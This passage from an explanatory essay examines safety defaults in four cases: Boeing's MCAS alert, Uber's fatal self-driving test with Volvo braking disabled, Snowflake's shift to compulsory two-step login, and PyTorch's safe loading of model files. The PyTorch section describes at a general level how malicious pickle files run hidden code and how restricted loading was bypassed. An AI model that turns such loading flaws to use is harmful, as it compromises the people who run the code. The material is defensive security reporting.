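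Boeing's later changes to MCAS protect against a bad sensor much more directly, because they don't depend on a pilot or mechanic noticing a message and interpreting it correctly. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so the gaps of 21 and 59 degrees in the two crashes would have kept it off. It can activate only once for each bad reading, with a force that pilots can overcome. Boeing also promised to make the alert work on every MAX and, according to its *737 MAX Updates*, no longer charges for the alert or the dial.

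### Manuals and certification for an alert that was not there

Boeing's August 2018 manual for Lion Air pictured the alert and gave the conditions that would trigger it, although Boeing had known for a year that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. Pilots who had flown the 737 NG would also have known the alert from that aircraft, and would have taken a display without the message to mean that the sensors agreed. Including the alert in the manual therefore did more harm than leaving it out, because it gave pilots a reason to trust readings they should have doubted. KNKT found that this could significantly reduce a crew's awareness of their situation.

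The FAA also based its approval on a Boeing system description that included the alert on every aircraft, and neither organisation noticed before the MAX entered service that the actual aircraft differed. In July 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that safety rules had not required the alert. Once it was part of the approved design, however, it had to be "installed and functional" on every MAX that Boeing built. Boeing was therefore not entitled to keep delivering aircraft without the alert, even though it thought the alert unnecessary. When the committee published its report in September 2020, it knew of no FAA penalty for this, and its leaders later wrote to ask the agency for a fuller account.

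Boeing's November 2018 bulletin said that the alert needed the dial, but only in a few words in parentheses. A reader could easily have taken this for a normal feature of the option. Boeing publicly acknowledged the defect on 29 April 2019, when it said that the alert "was not activated as intended", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019).

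The error was in the software and affected only aircraft without the dial. The manual and the specification both described the alert that Boeing had intended, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. To find it, an auditor would have had to feed disagreeing sensor readings into the version of the display without the dial. KNKT recommended that Boeing and the FAA ensure that the aircraft they certify and deliver have their intended functions.

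## Uber's self-driving test car: emergency braking switched off for testing

Uber deliberately switched off a working braking system in its self-driving test cars, whereas Boeing had disabled its alert by mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

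### The two braking systems

The Volvo came from the factory with City Safety, which warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It could detect pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. City Safety was on whenever a person drove the car, but it turned off automatically whenever the car switched to the self-driving software that Uber was testing.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for disabling the Volvo system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's braking commands over the other's if both sent them. Fortune (2018), reporting on the preliminary findings, wrote that Uber disabled the Volvo system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report gives that kind of reason only for the limits on Uber's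 own emergency braking.

Those limits were a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, and a maximum "jerk" of 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is how quickly the deceleration builds up. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision would take more than either limit allowed, Uber's software treated the situation as an emergency and followed these steps:

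1. It held back braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this "action suppression". The operator could take over during that second but got no alert when it began.
2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could now prevent the collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

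The car kept getting closer to the obstacle during the one-second wait, so the second step would usually apply only if the danger had eased by then.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed emergency actions because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. A 2018 Business Insider investigation quoted a November 2017 email in which Uber engineers wrote that emergency actions had "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Uber's crash record gives this worry some support. Its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, though sudden braking may not have been the cause.

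Comfort may also have been a reason. Two days before the engineers' email, a product document had set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a year-end demonstration. Employees told Business Insider that managers wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth ride. The email is good evidence that the engineers had a safety reason, but the claim about the chief executive depends largely on unnamed employees. The two motives are hard to separate because a developer can make a ride smoother by having the car brake for fewer things, as the blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* points out.

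### The last six seconds

The NTSB used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg and what it expected her to do.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar first detected her, about 350 feet ahead and outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
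| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her. |
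| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room left to steer around her; action suppression began. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turned the steering wheel. |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could no longer calculate how she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could have predicted that she would cross only by tracking her movement without reclassifying her, because it did not treat crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

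The one-second suppression used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact, but removing it alone would have helped only a little. Under the jerk limit, the brakes could take up to 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking immediately, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of a little over 20 mph.

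### What the Volvo system would have done

Volvo later ran a counterfactual replay, simulating how City Safety would have responded to the recorded events if it had been on. Volvo used the car's known position and speed, and created 20 versions of Herzberg's movement by varying her walking speed and crossing angle based on the video.

In the simulation, City Safety detected her as a collision risk from 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

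City Safety's simulated braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The large difference in outcome therefore arose mainly because City Safety braked at once, while Uber's software waited a second and then planned a gentle slowdown.

Volvo's result assumes that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. When the simulated braking began, the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed the NTSB gives for City Safety's pedestrian and cyclist detection. Volvo chose the 20 versions to cover a range of possible movements, so 17 out of 20 does not mean an 85% chance of avoiding the crash. On the other hand, the simulation assumed that the driver ignored the warning. The real operator was looking down at that moment, and a warning might have made her look up about a second and a half earlier.

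Volvo had an interest in showing that its product worked, but independent tests produced similar results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded only that City Safety "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

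### One operator in place of the brakes

Uber relied on the operator to prevent a crash because City Safety was off and Uber's own emergency braking was limited. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It also banned hand-held phones, and the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes posters about the ban beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe.

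The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

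People are poor at watching for rare failures in a machine that usually works. As a system gets more reliable, its operator tends to pay less attention, which researchers call automation complacency. By the time of the crash, Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. An operator who had looked away without consequence on earlier trips could easily come to think it was safe.

Uber's design made the operator's job harder because the software did not report what it had detected. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but sounded the alert only 0.2 seconds before, too late for anyone to respond effectively. Quartz noted that test drivers were in charge of new technology "with safeguards stripped away", apparently without full information about what the car was detecting.

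Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, reasoning that a new tablet had made recording simple enough. This let it run more cars and, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, doubled the mileage it could get from a pair of drivers. GM's self-driving company Cruise still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that the change removed someone who could have spotted a hazard and whose presence could have reminded the driver to pay attention. The change also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road.

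Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, so Uber could have checked whether operators were watching the road. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

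The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The operator broke a clear rule, but after the 18 earlier cases, Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would.

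### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

Uber now left the collision warning and automatic braking in Volvo's City Safety on while its own software drove. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies set rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake. Uber removed action suppression in stages and allowed its software to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The updated software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

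Two people again rode in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

Uber ran its own replay, feeding the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. That version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber's engineers already knew the details of this crash when they changed the software, so it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle crashes they had not seen. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but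 that was at speeds of up to 25 mph, so it is little evidence of what would happen at the 45 mph Uber had allowed in Tempe.

### Was the conflict a good reason to switch off the Volvo system?

Two independent braking systems can interfere with each other. One may brake while the other is steering around an obstacle, and a radar that misreads signals may cause braking for no reason. Uber's decision was also common practice. *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, a blog post on Uber's return to testing, says that self-driving teams normally disable built-in systems like this because the teams are replacing them. AI laboratories have also tested models without their production safeguards.

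The argument for switching off City Safety holds only if the replacement protects people at least as well, and Uber's did not. City Safety could brake to reduce the severity of a crash, whereas Uber's software braked hard only when it could prevent one, and even then used less than the car's full braking force. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection "without replacing their full capabilities". Uber relied on a human operator for the rest of the protection, and had recently reduced the number of operators in the car from two to one.

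The three decisions look more reasonable separately than together. Uber's software was supposed to replace City Safety, the operator was supposed to replace the software's emergency braking, and the tablet was supposed to replace a second operator. Someone needed to check which safeguards remained after all three. One engineer told Business Insider that a team at Uber might not know that another team had disabled a feature.

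No federal rule required such a check. In 2018 US law did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no vehicle safety standard by turning it off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted a requirement for new light vehicles, including braking for pedestrians, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

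The conflict was also temporary, as Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems within the nine months before testing resumed. Until then, Uber could have kept its cars on closed tracks, or tested at lower speeds with two people in each car. It could also have had its own software alert the operator as soon as it recognised an emergency, which would not have required the two braking systems to work together.

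## Two-step login: the Snowflake thefts and the move to compulsory enrolment

Unlike the pilots who lacked Boeing's alert or the pedestrians in the path of Uber's cars, users can often turn on login protection themselves, but many never do. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, a US company that stores and analyses other organisations' data in the cloud. Snowflake offered a second login check, but the accounts the thieves entered did not use it. The company has since been making the check compulsory in stages.

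### What a second factor stops

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity in addition to the password. WeLiveSecurity (2021) lists the three usual kinds of proof as something you know (such as a password), something you have (such as a phone or a physical key), and something you are (such as a fingerprint). A second password would add little, because a thief who can steal one can usually steal the other the same way.

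MFA mainly protects against attackers who already have the password. People reuse passwords, so a leak at one website can give attackers access to accounts at others. Criminals also use "infostealers", malicious programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer. According to CIO Dive, attackers got in with stolen logins in almost 40% of the 2023 ransomware cases where the security firm Mandiant could identify the entry point.

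Some second factors are much weaker than others. *Account Security*, a report from X (formerly Twitter), ranks text-message codes as the least secure. A criminal can hijack the phone number or trick the user into typing the code into a fake website. Codes from an app avoid the first problem but not the second. Security keys have built-in protection against fake websites. Microsoft will stop supporting text-message and phone-call codes from 1 February 2027, according to Penn State's *Changes coming to strengthen multifactor authentication protections* (2026).

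### How the thieves got in

Snowflake disclosed the attacks on 30 May 2024. Eleven days later Mandiant, which was investigating them with another security firm, CrowdStrike, said about 165 organisations had been warned that their data might be exposed, as reported in Axios' *About 165 orgs may have been affected in Snowflake incident* (2024). That figure counts warnings rather than confirmed thefts. CIO Dive reported that at least 100 customers were attacked. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* treated every organisation that was warned as a victim, which Mandiant had not done.

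The thieves logged in with real usernames and passwords. Infostealers had taken most of these from computers outside Snowflake's systems. SecurityWeek reports that some of the computers belonged to contractors, who also used them privately. Many of the passwords were old. The Stack quotes Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7% of the accounts used in the thefts had "prior credential exposure", in one case dating to November 2020. The thieves then demanded money from the companies whose data they held, and the Cloud Security Alliance puts their proceeds at more than $2 million.

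Mandiant found three weaknesses common to the thefts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The accounts did not use MFA, the stolen passwords still worked, and no network rules limited logins to trusted locations. Fixing any one of these would probably have stopped most of the logins.

The affected accounts lacked MFA, but that doesn't show how well MFA works, because Snowflake, Mandiant and CrowdStrike jointly described a campaign aimed at users who logged in with a password alone. Estimating how much MFA lowered the risk would require knowing how many customers used it.

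Snowflake itself also had demonstration accounts without MFA, although its corporate and production systems had it. An attacker used a former employee's login to enter those accounts. Snowflake reported that the accounts held no sensitive data and were not connected to its corporate or production systems.

### What administrators could and could not enforce

At the time, a customer's administrator could not require staff to use Snowflake's MFA. ITPro's *With hundreds of Snowflake credentials published on the dark web* quotes the company's support page, which told customers that "users must enroll themselves". A former Snowflake administrator, writing in iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), recalled having to ask colleagues repeatedly to enrol. Even if reminders persuaded 95% of a company's 200 users to enrol, a thief could still log in with the stolen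 password of any one of the other ten.

Administrators could also protect their data by restricting logins to trusted networks, or by having staff log in through the company's single sign-on service and requiring a second factor there. But ITPro describes login pages that offered both single sign-on and a Snowflake username and password. Where the password option still worked, a thief with a Snowflake password could avoid the company's MFA.

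Administrators could close that path with an authentication policy, which controls which login methods people may use. Snowflake's *January 29-30, 2024 — 8.4 Release Notes* (2024) list these policies as a preview. They became generally available only about a month before the company disclosed the thefts, according to its *April 30-May 07, 2024 — 8.17 Release Notes (with behavior changes)* (2024), and still had no option to require MFA enrolment.

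On 2 June Snowflake advised customers to "Enforce Multi-Factor Authentication on all accounts". A month later, it added the option that let administrators require it within Snowflake (*July 01-03, 2024 — 8.24 Release Notes*, 2024).

### From optional to compulsory

The later dates below come from Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*. "Human users" means people, not programs that log in automatically.

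| Date | Who must use a second factor with a password |
|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | Only users who have enrolled themselves |
| July 2024 | Also users whose administrator requires it |
| October 2024 | By default, human users in newly created customer accounts |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | All human users of Snowsight, Snowflake's web interface |
| May to July 2026 | Also new human users on every other path |
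| August to October 2026 (scheduled) | All human users on every path |

In July 2024 Snowflake also began prompting users without MFA to set it up. They could dismiss the prompt, but it came back after three days.

The October 2024 default did not apply to existing customers or, according to Snowflake's description of the change, to trial accounts. Administrators could still make MFA optional by setting their own policy, so it was on by default but not yet enforced.

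After MFA became compulsory on the web interface, people who already had a login could still connect with a password alone through other software, such as the business-intelligence tools that companies use to make charts and reports. A thief could try a stolen password there after it no longer worked on the website. The last stage removes this exception, though trial and "reader" accounts remain exempt.

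Snowflake postponed the final stage repeatedly. In December 2024 it planned to block all password-only logins by November 2025. A post from Snowflake (2025) gave March 2026 as the date for requiring MFA on every login path. The company later chose August 2026, and in October 2025 it moved the final deadline to October 2026, citing customers' complaints that the earlier timetable was too complex. Customers can also request extensions, according to Snowflake's *Feb 12, 2026* (2026), so some may finish later.

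### Who was responsible?

Snowflake maintained that the thefts did not result from a flaw, misconfiguration or breach of its platform, and Mandiant and CrowdStrike, which investigated, found no evidence against this. The company relied on the "shared responsibility" model common in cloud computing, in which the vendor protects the underlying systems and customers configure and manage their own data and logins. On that view, the affected customers were responsible for not having turned on the two-step login that Snowflake offered.

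Critics replied that vendors know many customers won't use MFA if it is optional. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told CIO Dive, "People, given the choice, will continue to choose the wrong thing." Ofer Maor of the security firm Mitiga accepted that vendors often start customers without MFA to make a product easier to adopt. But he pointed out that most business software, including Office 365, Google Workspace, Salesforce and Slack, then lets administrators require it.

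Kaustubh Medhe of the threat-intelligence company Cyble warned against shifting too much of the burden to vendors, because customers might then take less care. The thefts give his concern some support. Customers had left passwords unchanged for as long as four years, TechTarget reports, and had not restricted where logins could come from. A vendor can't easily set network rules for its customers, because only the customers know which locations they trust.

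The shared-responsibility argument is much weaker for MFA. It depends on the customer being able to configure the control, but the organisation that owned the data could not require its users to use MFA. Only the users themselves could turn it on, and people tend to keep the default. Snowflake released an option to require MFA within six weeks of disclosing the thefts. It may have started work on the option earlier, but the speed suggests that there was no great technical obstacle.

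Charlie Winckless of the research firm Gartner described a middle position, in which the customer remains accountable but the vendor supplies secure defaults and explains the risks of changing them. Snowflake has moved towards this position. It had not signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge when CIO Dive covered the dispute, but by September 2024 it had signed and presented its new default as part of that commitment. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes the company's approach as a "shared destiny model".

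### Uptake and compromise figures from Twitter, Google and Microsoft

Three large companies have published figures on how many people use a second factor or how much it helps. Each was reporting on its own product, and none of the figures comes from a controlled experiment.

| Company | Figure | Who is compared with whom |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2.6% of active accounts used a second factor in the second half of 2021. | Nobody; this is the share who had opted in. |
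| Google | Compromises fell by 50% among more than 150 million automatically enrolled users. | The same users before and after, according to Google's director of account security |
| Microsoft | MFA can block more than 99.9% of attacks that try to take over accounts. | Apparently, accounts with MFA and accounts without it |

Twitter's MFA enrolment rate had barely moved, from 2.3% in the second half of 2020 to 2.5% and then 2.6% over the next two half-years. This is good evidence of how few people opt in, especially as the company had no reason to publish such a low number if it were wrong. It doesn't measure how many accounts attackers took over, or how many people would have kept MFA if Twitter had turned it on for them. If those who enrolled were likelier targets than average, MFA covered more than 2.6% of the risk.

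*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported a 50% reduction in account compromises after Google automatically turned on two-step verification, its name for two-step login, for more than 150 million people and required it for over 2 million YouTube creators. News reports disagreed about what the 50% meant. 9to5Google quoted Google as comparing enrolled accounts with "those not enrolled", and SC Magazine also reported that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as unenrolled ones. But Kim told Dark Reading, for *Google Cuts User Account Compromises in Half With Simple Change*, that the figure was the improvement among users once they had the second step, not a comparison of two populations.

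A before-and-after figure avoids the problem that enrolled and unenrolled users may differ, but the drop may partly reflect rarer attacks or improvements to Google's other defences over the same months. Kim cautioned that the first users enrolled might have been more careful than average, and expected later groups to benefit more. Google could have learned more by choosing at random which accounts to enrol first and comparing them with those still waiting. Its announcement gave no count of compromised accounts, so outsiders can't tell how many break-ins a 50% drop represents.

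Microsoft's 99.9% figure is harder to interpret. Dark Reading traces it to research suggesting that nearly all compromised accounts lacked a second factor. How much protection that implies depends on how many accounts used one. If 99.9% of compromised accounts had no second factor and 22% of all accounts used one, the accounts with one were about 99.6% less likely to be compromised than the rest. If only 1% of all accounts used one, they were about 90% less likely. Organisations that turn on MFA probably also take other precautions, which would make MFA look more effective than it is.

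Dark Reading also cites Microsoft data showing that only around 22% of organisations on Microsoft's Active Directory login service used MFA. Microsoft has a group of protections for organisations, called "security defaults", that includes MFA. Neither figure compares organisations on those defaults with the rest, so they don't measure the effect of changing the default.

Google's 50% is the most useful of these figures for judging automatic enrolment, because it covers people the company enrolled rather than volunteers. It is far below Microsoft's 99.9%, perhaps because Google already blocked many of the simpler attacks. But the share of accounts covered matters more than that difference. A perfect second factor on 2.6% of accounts would prevent 2.6% of compromises if those users face average risk, while one that halved the risk on every account would prevent 50%.

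### What compulsion costs

Users who lose the phone they use as a second factor can't log in. Google therefore urged users to add a recovery phone number and email address before it enrolled them. Recovery creates more work for support staff and gives attackers another target, because someone who can persuade the company to reset a login doesn't need the second factor. Kim's announcement reported the benefit of enrolment but gave no figures for lockouts or support requests.

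According to Snowflake (2025), the company interviewed more than 100 customers about obstacles to MFA. They wanted to use second factors that their organisations had already approved, but Snowflake had offered only Cisco's Duo. They also needed an option for business-intelligence software that accepted only a username and password. For that software, Snowflake added access tokens, which can replace a password but expire, carry limited permissions by default and work only alongside network rules. It also added support for authenticator apps and for passkeys, which let people confirm a login with a fingerprint or a device's PIN.

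Delay probably made compulsory MFA harder to introduce. Snowflake could turn MFA on for new customers within five months of disclosing the thefts because they had no existing connections to break. Established customers had spent years building reports and data transfers that relied on passwords, and Snowflake gave them until late 2026 to replace those passwords.

Service accounts, which programs use to log in without a person present, are the hardest case. A program that copies sales data every night can't check a phone or scan a fingerprint. If these accounts were exempt from MFA but kept their passwords, a thief could still log in with a stolen password alone. Snowflake's solution is to stop programs from using passwords and have them log in with a cryptographic key or a token from another login service.

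Snowflake created a temporary category, "legacy service", for programs that needed more time. Users in this category could still log in with a password alone, even to the web interface, where MFA had become compulsory for people. Administrators assign the categories, so an account's protection depended partly on whether they had labelled it correctly. Snowflake planned to remove the category in the final stage. Keboola, a data-platform company, announced in a notice titled *Action Required* that the change would begin on 7 September 2026 on the Snowflake accounts it runs. It expected most projects to continue unchanged but told customers to check for configurations that still depended on a password.

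## PyTorch: how a safe loading option became the default

PyTorch is a free software library that many researchers and companies use to build AI models. Since late 2022 it has offered a safer way to open saved model files, but for more than two years programmers had to turn it on themselves. The maintainers made it the default in January 2025. That April, a public notice revealed that in earlier versions the protection could fail even for people who had turned it on.

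### Why opening a model file can run hidden code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which PyTorch keeps in arrays called tensors. Many people download models that others have trained, often from Hugging Face, the largest public collection. PyTorch traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions create a number or a list, while others fetch a Python function by name and call it with values from the file. Pickle needs function calls to rebuild complicated objects, but whoever made the file chooses which functions to call. So an attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or take control of the computer, and these run before the user does anything with the model.

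*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts have warned about this publicly since 2011 and that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. Malicious models are rare. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites monitoring that found 91 in three months on a site that now hosts more than two million models.

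### From option to default

PyTorch opens saved files with `torch.load`. In version 1.13, the maintainers added an option, `weights_only`, that limits what a pickle file can do. With the option on, PyTorch still follows the file's instructions, but it uses only functions and classes on a short approved list instead of any the file names. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)* describes the original list, which covered tensors, the parts needed to store them, and simple types such as numbers, text and lists. If a file calls for anything else, loading stops with an error.

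The option was off by default. A programmer could turn it on for a single load or, through a separate setting, for a whole program. The developers of Haystack, a library for building software on top of language models, tried to use that setting to protect all their users by default, but they ran into a bug in PyTorch and expected to wait for the next release.

From version 2.4, PyTorch warned programmers that the default would change. The maintainers changed it in the nightly test versions in November 2024, and *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, told users what to expect. The notice mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large training runs by hiding code in saved models, so files from colleagues could be dangerous too. Version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, included the new default. In its release announcement, PyTorch (2025) called the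 change an "important security improvement measure" and acknowledged that it was incompatible with some existing programs.

Files that held only ordinary weights loaded as before, but files that held an entire model, including its structure, stopped loading because rebuilding a model requires classes outside the approved list. Some other common contents, such as NumPy arrays, also caused errors. Programmers could add the missing items to the list, usually by following instructions in the error message, or set `weights_only=False`. The TorchFix tool helped them find where their code relied on the default.

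Setting the option to `False` is the quicker fix, but it brings back the old danger for every file that line of code opens. Extending the list is safer, though programmers have to judge which functions are harmless.

Kellas and colleagues measured how often this problem arises in 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which people publish models, that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed something outside PyTorch's list. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries deal with the problem by turning the protection off. The text-analysis library flair does this inside its own loading function, so people who call that function never see the option and don't benefit from the new default.

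A separate allowlist for each library would break fewer models than a single allowlist for all libraries. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that analyses a library's code to work out what its genuine models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, more than PyTorch's restricted loader did.

The new default also does not protect people who stay on an older version of PyTorch. To protect them, other developers have to turn the option on in their own code, and some have been slow to do so. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, which runs trained models, turned it on in two of its scripts only in April 2026, according to *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints (#28097)*.

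### When the option was on and still failed

On 18 April 2025, OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, published *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). It reported that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`, and rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's own security documentation had treated the option as safe. Users who followed this official advice were therefore still exposed.

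`torch.load` passed files in TorchScript format to a different loader, and the fix appears to have been to block that path when the safe loading option is on. The approved list does not seem to have been the problem.

The option was still worth using in those versions because it stopped ordinary malicious pickle files, and an attacker had to know about this particular flaw to get past it. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* gives a score equivalent to about a 0.2% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. That score is separate from the severity rating, which describes how bad a successful attack would be.

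Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw, so people who upgraded in January got both the new default and the fix. Anyone still on 2.5.1 needed to upgrade, even if their code used the right setting everywhere.

A second flaw, made public in January 2026, let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory despite the restriction, and possibly run code that way. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 and lists 2.10 as the first version without it. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the Linux distribution's packages of PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

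| PyTorch version | Restricted loading | Which of the two flaws affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.13 | Not available | Neither, because there is no restriction to bypass |
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Off by default | Both |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | On by default | The memory flaw |
| 2.10 and later | On by default | Neither |

In October 2025, between the two disclosures, the maintainers added a description of the option's limitations to PyTorch's security policy, according to the change history of *Serialization semantics*.

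People tend to trust a setting with a reassuring name. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had shared or loaded models. When the script had `weights_only=True` instead of `False`, average comfort with loading the model rose from 5.9 to 7.0 out of 10, and the number who worried about hidden code fell from 28 to 13. Some of that confidence was reasonable because the option does reduce the risk.

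The effect was larger for Keras, another AI library, whose equivalent setting is called `safe_mode`. Comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8, and the number of respondents worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. Yet the same researchers found several ways around `safe_mode`. Keras ignored the setting without warning when loading files in an older format. The Keras team fixed this, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on `safe_mode` for protection against malicious files. The survey was small and recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so it can't show how common these beliefs are.

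### How common pickle files and unsafe loading remain

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and 21% offered no other format. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle models in 929 (9.3%).

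Qin and colleagues looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier count included popular repositories of any age. The figures therefore do not show that pickle's share fell by four-fifths in a year. New models probably use pickle less often, but people keep downloading the old ones. Some new models from large organisations also still use pickle, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million monthly downloads.

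A pickle file endangers only the people who open it without protection, so the way programs load these files also matters. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of these mentioned in 5,040 public GitHub repositories. They then analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding test code, and identified 533 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could run hidden code.

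In 261 of those places, the programmer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. In the other 272, the program used a convenient loading function that had no such safeguard, so changing a setting would not have helped.

The 261 cases somewhat overstate the present danger because they include calls to `torch.load` that don't mention `weights_only`, and PyTorch has protected such calls by default since version 2.6. The same line of code can therefore be unsafe on one computer and restricted on another, depending on the installed version. A flagged model may also be harmless. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. But Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of code that checked where a model had come from or whether someone had altered it.

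### A format with nothing to run

In September 2022, around the time PyTorch was adding its option, Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format that avoids the problem in another way. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then the header, which lists each tensor's name and type, and then the tensors' numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading a file does not run code from it.

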